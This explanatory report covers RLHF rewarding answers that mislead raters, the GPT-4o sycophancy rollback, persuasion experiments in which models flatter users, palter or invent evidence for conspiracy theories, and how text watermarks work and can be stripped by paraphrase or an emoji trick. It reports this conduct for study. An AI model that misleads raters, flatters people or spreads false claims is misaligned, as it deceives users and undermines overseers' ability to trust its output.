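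The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. Overseers often approve summaries of documents they haven't read, but a developer who wants correct answers has good reason to show the document to the model being trained. The jump from 41.0% to 65.1% is therefore a poor estimate of what competent RLHF does to raters, and better evidence of what happens when the reward doesn't depend on the truth.

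The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that raters would be harder to fool after the repairs. They looked only briefly at the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programs, which makes the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% the more reliable result.

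*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides similar but inconclusive evidence. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. However, these results measure misleading language, and an answer can contain a weasel word and still be correct.

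Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But they question how often this incentive produces misleading answers in ordinary training with paid raters, where correct answers also tend to win approval.

### How much an approval is worth

Bayes' rule, which gave the share of a detector's flags that are right, also gives the share of approved answers that are right. Here the base rate is the share of all answers that are right, the detection rate is the rate at which raters approve right answers, and the false-alarm rate is the wrong-approval rate. Suppose that half of the answers are right and that raters approve 80% of the right ones. With the wrong-approval rates for the task-specific reward, an approved answer is right 66% of the time before training and 55% after. An answer picked at random would be right 50% of the time, so the gain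 from picking an approved answer falls from 16 percentage points to 5, a loss of about two-thirds.

The assumed 80% is too high for these raters. If half of the answers were right, the published error rates imply that raters approved only about 55% of right answers before training and 48% after. An approved answer would then be right 57% of the time before training and 42% after, so after training, approval would be evidence that an answer was wrong. For the general reward, the same calculation gives 58% and 51%. These figures are rough because the rates at which raters approved wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

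Rater approval would still add little information if the model were better. Suppose that answers are right 72% of the time, as in the repaired experiment, while raters still approve 80% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. An approved answer would be right 76% of the time, only four points above the model's own accuracy. A developer who looked only at approved answers could easily give the review process credit for the model's accuracy.

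### Why raters reward agreement

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the person who asked, which is called sycophancy. A rater may prefer such an answer because it seems supportive, even when they recognize that it is too kind to the user.

Evidence that raters favor agreement goes back at least to 2023, when Sharma and colleagues analyzed human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that they found raters more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimizing for a model of those preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. According to Shapira and colleagues, the preference remained after Sharma's group controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

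Shapira and colleagues then checked whether current reward models have the same bias. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

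So the reward favored correction on most questions, and RLHF does not always teach models to agree. To see how the scores affect answers, the researchers had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the final one more sycophantic where the reward favored agreement, and less so where it favored correction. Overall, the model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

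Counting how often raters prefer agreeing answers to corrections isn't enough to predict which the reward will favor on average, because a strong rejection of the worst flattery can outweigh a mild preference for the rest. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in each of nine comparisons, but only 1% do in a tenth. The reward depends on the logarithm of the odds, so the nine mild preferences add up to 3.6 and the single strong one contributes −4.6. On average, the correction gets the higher reward.

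Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because that person is likely to share the mistake in the prompt. Chatbot feedback buttons collect ratings from exactly that person, and OpenAI had added ratings from such buttons to its training shortly before its best-known failure of this kind.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

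On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how the update passed review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of the chatbot's memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI normally combines many reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

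Before release, the model generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, where a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behavior with everyone else's. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length. Some of them said its behavior felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy.

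OpenAI trusted the good numbers over the testers' unease and released the model. It finished the rollout on April 25 and watched the results over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It has since said that launching was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was less independent of the model's training than it looked. The company had trained the model to get a thumbs-up, and the test then measured whether users liked it, partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company could therefore expect a good result whether the answers had become more useful or only more pleasing. The offline evaluations were a separate check, but they measured other qualities. Only the testers had noticed anything relevant, which was a change in style. Nobody could yet connect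 that change to a fault, but in this case there was one.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation, that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account includes figures, and OpenAI describes its diagnosis as an early assessment. It published no test of the update without the thumbs-up signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from that signal rather than the other changes. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and hold back a model over concerns about behavior even when A/B tests look good.

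### What flattering advice does to people

Controlled experiments can measure separately what users think of flattering advice and how it affects them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

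These rates leave out answers that took no clear side. For a typical model, only about 30% of the answers to requests for advice contained an explicit verdict. Those verdicts were usually the ones users would have wanted, but the endorsement rate of nearly nine in ten does not apply to everything users brought to the models.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of the Reddit conflicts and read advice that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. One of these two also varied whether the advice supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the remaining experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after sycophantic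 advice:

| | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the sycophantic advice as better and trusted it more. It also left them more certain and less willing to apologize. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". Those who believed the advice came from an AI thought less of it, but its effect on them was no smaller.

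Even an advantage of 0.46 points in rated quality could matter in training. Judging by its margin of error, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If they follow a bell curve, then about 59% of the time, a randomly chosen person who got sycophantic advice would rate it higher than a randomly chosen person who got critical advice would rate theirs. In the earlier example, a preference of almost the same size turned inventing a statistic from an occasional fault into a habit.

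Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from these results. Every participant got either approval or disapproval, with no neutral replies, because the researchers found that people often took those as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite. In the live chats, nobody knew who had really been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain. The average effect would still be worrying, because the chatbot took their side whatever they had done.

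Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a later study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt that they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The default model had about the same effects as the affirming one. Users may not have learned as much as they felt they had, but their own reports still favored one chatbot for enjoyment and another for benefit, and a thumbs-up button probably captures more of the enjoyment.

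### Corrections that readers miss

Newer models often contradict a user who is wrong, but many users don't notice the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements taken from exam questions in five languages. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student asking for study resources on the topic or a professor asking for academic papers mentioned the statement in passing.

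The models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers to the students and professors. Typically, fewer than half of those answers said outright that the statement was wrong. The rest used softer phrases, such as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Of all the answers to students and professors, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually with the pushback last. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was 60.1%. The models were also more deferential when the user attributed the false statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

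The researchers showed some of these answers to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the accuracy of each false statement before and after reading the answer. To hide the purpose of the test, the researchers asked participants to pick useful search terms from the answer. Among English and German speakers, only an outright refutation reliably lowered belief in the statement. Even after one, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback. The answers averaged about 47 lines, and the correction took up two or three of them.

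Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only the answers that combined affirmation with indirect pushback had a significant effect. With three languages and four types of answer, each group had only about 25 people, so this difference could be due to chance. The low overall rates are harder to dismiss, although people reading for search terms will miss more than people checking a fact.

A test that checks whether a model pushed back would score many of these answers as honest, even though the person who asked still believes the false statement. Most of the models could have corrected more of these statements, since they contradicted them more often when the prompt asked directly whether the statements were true.

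## Are the most convincing AI arguments also the most accurate?

Persuasion experiments measure how much a model changes people's beliefs, which doesn't require anyone to rate its answers. In the largest study so far, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of the models' 466,769 factual claims. The study's three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK.

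Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating of the people the model tried to persuade, minus the average for a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This effect averaged 9.4 points across all the versions tested. When the researchers contacted people who had talked with GPT-4o again a month later, 36–42% of its effect remained.

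### What made the models more persuasive

The researchers tested several ways to increase the effect:

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks each reply (open Llama models) | 7.3 points | +2.3 |
| A reward model picks each reply (leading commercial models) | 9.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | +0.4 |

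The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. RLHF also uses a reward model, but it predicts approval. The largest gain from post-training was 51%, probably for Llama 3.1 8B. Hackenburg and colleagues report in their preprint that the reward model raised this small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o.

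Telling the model to use facts and evidence increased persuasion by 27% over a prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. This was the best of the eight strategies tested. Two popular techniques from political campaigning did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

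Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear will make AI persuasive, added less than half a point on average and never more than one point. Some versions used the participant's age, party and ideology as well as their stated reasons. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

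### The cost in accuracy

To check the claims, the researchers had an AI model with web search score each one from 0 to 100, and they counted scores above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The share was lower when the most persuasive models got the most persuasive prompt:

| Share of claims that were accurate | Other prompts | Facts-and-evidence prompt |
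|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

These percentages understate the change in what participants read, because the prompt also increased the number of claims. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the facts-and-evidence prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Participants in the facts-and-evidence condition therefore saw roughly 15 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones, instead of at most 8 and 2.

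The researchers also estimated how persuasive someone could make an AI by combining the best model, prompt and training. They predicted which combinations would persuade most, and in the 500 conversations ranked highest, the effect was 15.9 points. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, or nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation. Across all conversations, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

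More persuasive models were not always much less accurate. The reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by only 2.2 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised that share by 4.9 points and left their persuasiveness about the same. The largest drop came from OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o, whose March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version but had a share of accurate claims 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not said what it changed, so outsiders can't tell whether one change caused both results.

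### Is it the number of claims that persuades?

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the prompts and the reward model at random, so their experiments show that these caused the changes in persuasion and accuracy. They did not randomize the number of claims, so the evidence that claims increased persuasion is correlational. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the 17 additional claims in the most persuasive conversations would account for about 5 of the 6.5 additional points. But a prompt that produces more claims may also make replies longer or more confident. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also very uncertain (0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts.

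False claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. Llama 3.1 405B did not become more persuasive when told to use made-up information. This was a weak test, since the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims also had no positive link with persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

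A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the role of volume more directly. It compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Even after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters who returned were 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI. The researchers then limited some models to human length and speed, which cut their claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. These models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

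The researchers assigned this limit at random, so the result is good evidence that the models' advantage depended on how much they could write. It doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because length and speed changed too. In these experiments, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. We would expect this difference if participants gave credit for false claims as well as true ones.

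### Why a dense argument impresses people

Readers usually have good reason to trust an argument with a lot of evidence. Finding evidence takes a person time, and there is usually more of it to find for a true conclusion than for a false one. Suppose human writers give a lot of detailed evidence for 60% of the right conclusions they defend and 20% of the wrong ones. A reader who starts out thinking a conclusion is 50% likely to be right should raise that to 75% after seeing such evidence.

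Now suppose a model can produce an equally dense case for 95% of conclusions, whether right or wrong. The density then gives no information, and the probability should stay at 50%. This is true even if every claim is accurate, because a model that has to defend one side can select the facts that suit it. A reader who still responds as if a person had done the research will be too confident.

Participants in the debater experiments did not make up for this by noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up". Their feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

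People respond to warnings that a model is biased, but the warnings don't necessarily make their beliefs more accurate. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions that participants held. Telling participants that the model was biased against their party made the correction 28% less effective, so they kept more of their mistaken belief.

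### Accurate arguments also persuade

Research on conspiracy theories provides the best evidence that persuasion does not require inaccuracy. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they removed features of these conversations one at a time to see which were necessary. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, but by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference.

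One of their results counts against the idea that more claims are always better. A version that kept its replies short made about 18 claims per conversation rather than 26. If each claim were worth 0.30 points, as in the political experiments, this should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, the estimated effect was 2.7 points larger, with an interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. The value of a claim could easily differ between political opinions and conspiracy theories. Most of the effect may also come from a few facts that answer a person's own reasons.

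A model may not need many facts to persuade people. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) examined conversations soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, when little was known. The AI still reduced belief in conspiracy theories, although it used less factual argument than it did against older theories and more often urged caution about drawing conclusions.

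However, these studies had the AI argue only for the side with the better evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue either for or against it. Fact-checking found that 91% of the theories were false. Two of the experiments differed mainly in whether the model had an instruction to use only accurate arguments:

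| | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief, standard model | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Change in belief, accuracy instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| False claims, standard model | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| False claims, accuracy instruction | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the instruction, the model was about equally persuasive arguing for and against the theories, even though the share of false claims was five times as high in its arguments for them. The instruction made little difference when the model argued against a theory, but it cut the effect of arguing for one by about two-thirds. So a model loses little persuasive power by being accurate when it defends a position that the evidence supports.

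Part of that drop came from the 15% of these conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect while making few false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this paltering. For example, a model could make a safe medicine seem dangerous by listing its real side effects without saying how rare they are. An overseer who checked every sentence of such an argument would find no error but could still reach the wrong conclusion.

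Some evidence suggests that the truth has an advantage. In an experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people who had heard arguments for a theory believed it less than they had at the start. This correction worked because the researchers knew which conversations had been misleading, and an overseer usually won't know that.

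Newer models differed widely when the researchers told them to promote a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory anyway, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three mostly complied:

| Model arguing for the theory | Claims that were false | Increase in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 23 points |
| Grok 4 | 82% | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 |

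The model with the fewest false claims had the largest effect. Three models are too few to show that accuracy helped, but nothing here suggests that more false claims made a model more convincing.

### Uneven accuracy in election campaigns

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The experiments covered the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do. According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), arguments based on facts and evidence, such as those about policy, were more persuasive than arguments about a candidate's character. In the Canadian and Polish experiments,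 preventing the model from making factual claims made it much less persuasive.

In all three countries, models that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those that supported the opponent. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Vargiu and Nai note that such imbalances can arise even when models are told to stay truthful, and suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the models' knowledge. Stricter fact-checking of one side could also explain part of the gap.

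If the gap is real, the accuracy of a model's arguments depends partly on which position it is defending. An overseer who finds a model's case for one option sound should not assume that its case for another is equally reliable.

### From political opinions to a model's work

Most of the political questions had no reference answer, so a person who moved 10 points toward a policy had not necessarily made a mistake. Participants also had little reason to check what they read. An overseer who reviews a model's code or medical advice is responsible for the decision, may know the subject, and can sometimes run a test. These differences could make the overseer harder to persuade.

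Even within politics, the prompts that best changed opinions were not always the best at changing actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could encourage people to sign real petitions. The facts-and-evidence prompt was again among the best at changing opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies at getting signatures. It raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. We therefore can't use the figure of 0.30 points per claim to predict how often an engineer will approve faulty code.

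The conspiracy experiments are closer to an overseer's task, because most of the theories were false and participants had to judge whether they were true. They suggest that a model can argue about as convincingly for a wrong conclusion as for a right one when people start out unsure and don't check its claims. Wen and colleagues' raters, who could consult the source text, also accepted wrong answers that came with invented statistics.

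In the debater experiments, the AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months. This decline offers little protection to overseers, who usually decide whether to accept an output soon after reading it. The size of the effect on overseers is unclear, because none of these experiments varied the number of claims in a model's work while people judged it against a gold label.

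## What can watermarks and signed records establish?

Ordinary detectors respond to style, which may be related to the quality of a text, but a watermark's pattern need not be related to quality because the developer chooses it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, recalls proposing in 2022, while at OpenAI, to replace part of the randomness in a model's choice of tokens with numbers that look random but depend on a secret key. The method, often called Gumbel-max, works as follows:

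1. A function combines the key with the last few tokens of the text and turns them into a seed for a random-number generator.
2. The generator gives every candidate token a number r, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. If p is the model's probability for a token, the program computes r^(1/p) for each candidate and picks the token with the largest result.

Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. If the key gives "overcast" an r of 0.5 and "grey" 0.7, the results are 0.31 and 0.41, so the model writes "grey". The numbers would be different after a different opening, and the model might write "overcast".

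The exponent ensures that each token is chosen with exactly the probability p that the model assigns it. If r is uniform, −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens at rate p, and the token with the largest r^(1/p) has the shortest waiting time. The probability that an event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The model's probabilities add up to 1, so that probability is p.

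To check a text, the detector needs the key but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). People choose their words without regard to r, so in unmarked text each term averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. A text of 200 unmarked tokens therefore scores 200 on average, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.

Marked text scores higher because a token with a high r is more likely to be chosen. If every choice were between two equally likely tokens, the one with the higher r would always be chosen, each term would average 1.5, and 200 tokens would score about 300. That is about seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Unmarked text would score that high roughly once in three billion attempts.

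For someone without the key, each token of a marked answer is as probable as it would have been without the mark. If no short sequence of tokens recurs within the answer, the same is true of the whole answer. The total variation distance between marked and unmarked answers is then zero, so no detector or reader, however expert, could tell them apart without the key. For someone with the key and enough text, the distance is close to 1.

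The guarantee is weaker when the same few tokens recur, because the generator then produces the same numbers. *TextSeal2* (2026) notes that this preserves the probabilities of individual tokens but not of whole answers. Plain Gumbel-max also gives the same answer every time someone repeats a prompt, so a user who asked for a story idea twenty times would get the same idea each time. Nobody could detect this loss of variety from a single answer.

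Newer methods restore some of the variety. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, 2026, describes a watermark that picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request. OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, leaves part of each choice to ordinary chance.

### Tournaments and green lists

Google's SynthID-Text, the watermark that Dathathri and colleagues tested on Gemini, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The program draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each one a number. In every match, the candidate with the higher number advances. The detector recomputes the numbers for the tokens in a text and averages them.

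This need not distort the model's choices, as the case of two candidates shows. The key's numbers are unrelated to the tokens' probabilities, so the first and second draws win equally often. Each draw follows the model's probabilities, so the winner does too. SynthID-Text also has a setting that gives up this property for a stronger signal.

An older method does change the probabilities. At each step, the program uses the key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a fixed amount to the model's raw score for every green token. The detector counts green tokens. Suppose a model would write "grey" 90% of the time and "leaden" 10%, each word is green half the time, and the program adds 2 to green scores. The probability of "leaden" rises to 45% when only "leaden" is green and falls to 1.5% when only "grey" is green. Averaged over all four combinations of green and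 red, "leaden" appears about 17% of the time instead of 10%, so the watermark makes the model's second choice more common.

When Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude in August 2026, much of the anger at watermarks was about this kind of distortion. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the technology writer John Gruber argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and that a model should write "bananas" rather than "pineapple" only because the word fits better. He described the method in terms of green and red lists. Aaronson replied that the original text "was only ever a cloud of probabilities" until the program drew from it.

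Aaronson is right about the method Anthropic says it uses. A writer who objects to the choice between "bananas" and "pineapple" being random is objecting to sampling, which made such choices random before anyone added a key. Gruber's argument does apply to green lists and to SynthID-Text in its stronger setting. Readers have to take Anthropic's word that it uses neither, because nobody outside the company can inspect its configuration.

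### What happened to quality in tests

The mathematics covers only an ideal sampler, so tests are still useful. In Google's comparison on Gemini, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Gruber fairly objects that nobody clicks thumbs-down over a choice of fruit, and the GPT-4o update showed how much such ratings can miss. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

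The best independent evidence comes from *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). They ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open models. For each of 500 prompts, they generated one answer with the watermark and two without it, changing only the random seed between the unmarked two. Comparing the unmarked answers shows how much ordinary runs differ. They also had the models write ten programs for each of 364 coding problems.

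| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity from the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity from a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| AI judge's win rate for marked prose | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Programs that passed their tests, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Programs that passed their tests, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |

On prose, the watermark changed the results no more than a new seed did. The 3.1-point drop on Llama's programs is statistically significant and harder to explain, since the method should leave each token's probability unchanged. One possibility is that code repeats the same short sequences many times, so a single key can lead to the same bad token choice in many programs. If so, another key might have raised the score. Nemecek and colleagues also used an AI judge instead of human readers, so they could have missed subtle losses of style.

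### Text that carries little signal

A watermark can only use choices that the model has left open. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work. Once the model has written "Principia", "Mathematica" is nearly certain to follow, so the key has practically no effect on the choice. Under the scoring rule above, a token that was certain adds 1 on average, the same as a token in unmarked text.

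Suppose that only 20 of the 200 tokens in a text offered an even choice between two words, and the rest were forced. The expected score is then 180 + 20 × 1.5 = 210, less than one standard deviation above the average for unmarked text. In a 5,000-token text with the same proportion of even choices, the expected score is 250 above the unmarked average and the standard deviation is 71, so a detector could usually find the mark. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) prove more generally, for a related scheme, that the expected score exceeds the length of the text by an amount proportional to the text's entropy, a measure of how open the model's choices were.

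If Claude corrects only the grammar of an essay, it mostly copies the person's words, and the watermark can attach only to the few corrections. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the mark can attach throughout. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a communications team could watermark its own press releases as AI text by having Claude clean up or translate them. On Anthropic's account, this risk is real for translation but small for light cleanup.

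Aaronson expects most code to leave plenty of room for a watermark, since programmers can choose variable names and write a + b or b + a. But Nemecek and colleagues found AUROCs of only 0.55 and 0.57 on their programs, close to guessing, and between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. These were short exercises, though, and fewer than 1% of those written by Gemma reached 200 tokens. A large software project might well carry a detectable watermark even though a single function doesn't.

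Published detection rates for other text vary widely:

| Watermark and tester | Text | False-alarm rate | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, Nemecek and colleagues | Prose, 200 tokens | 1% | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, Nemecek and colleagues | Prose, 400 tokens | 1% | 56–59% |
| textGrain, OpenAI | Psychology, 200 tokens | 1% | about 80% |
| textGrain, OpenAI | Psychology, 400 tokens | 1% | about 95% |
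| Keyrings, Mistral | 256 tokens | 0.1% | 91–95% |

The OpenAI figures are from October 2026, as reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's detector did substantially worse on mathematics. The table can't be used to rank the methods because the tests used different models, prompts and detectors. Nemecek and colleagues, for instance, used the simplest SynthID-Text detector, not the trained one that Google also provides. Each company's own comparison favors its own product. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, and Mistral says Keyrings beats both.

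### What editing does to the mark

Changing one word damages a watermark beyond that word. Each r depends on the tokens before it, so the detector also computes the wrong values of r for the next few words.

Suppose r depends on the four preceding tokens, and an editor changes a quarter of the tokens at random. A token keeps its original r only if it and the four before it are untouched, which happens 0.75⁵ = 24% of the time. In the example with two equally likely words, the expected score for 200 tokens falls from 300 to 224. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 234, so a detector that caught nearly every text before editing would now catch about a quarter. OpenAI measured a similar drop, with detection falling to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed.

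Using only a few preceding tokens is a compromise that helps the watermark survive editing. Goldwasser explains in *Watermarking Notes* that if the numbers depended on the whole preceding text, a single change near the start would erase the watermark from everything after it.

Watermarks also differ in how well they withstand edits. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied detection as texts get longer and a shrinking share of the tokens keeps the mark. If a tenth of the tokens in a 10,000-token text still carry the mark, their result implies, ignoring constant factors, that Gumbel-max stays detectable as long as the model's most likely token at each step has a probability below about 99%. The limit for the basic version of textGrain is about 90%, so it needs much less predictable text. They trace this weakness to a detail of textGrain's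 construction and give an example of another scheme that leaves as much to chance but remains detectable where textGrain does not.

Someone who wants to remove a watermark has easier options than editing by hand. Aaronson mentions translating the text into French and back, or having another model paraphrase it. A user could also ask the model to put an emoji after every word, then delete the emojis. The model's choices were seeded by preceding tokens that included the emojis, so deleting them gives the detector the wrong seeds. One theoretical result is that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark can survive an attacker who can judge quality and generate rewrites.

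### Signed records

Under C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a file can carry another kind of evidence, a signed note that records where the content came from and how someone created or edited it. The company that issues the note signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use the same standard.

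A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark score, because forging it would require the private key. But the signed record is separate from the content and easy to lose. OpenAI warns that uploading a file, converting it to another format or taking a screenshot can remove the record, so the company also adds an invisible SynthID watermark to its images. Plain text has no place to store a record, so a paragraph copied from a signed document won't carry one.

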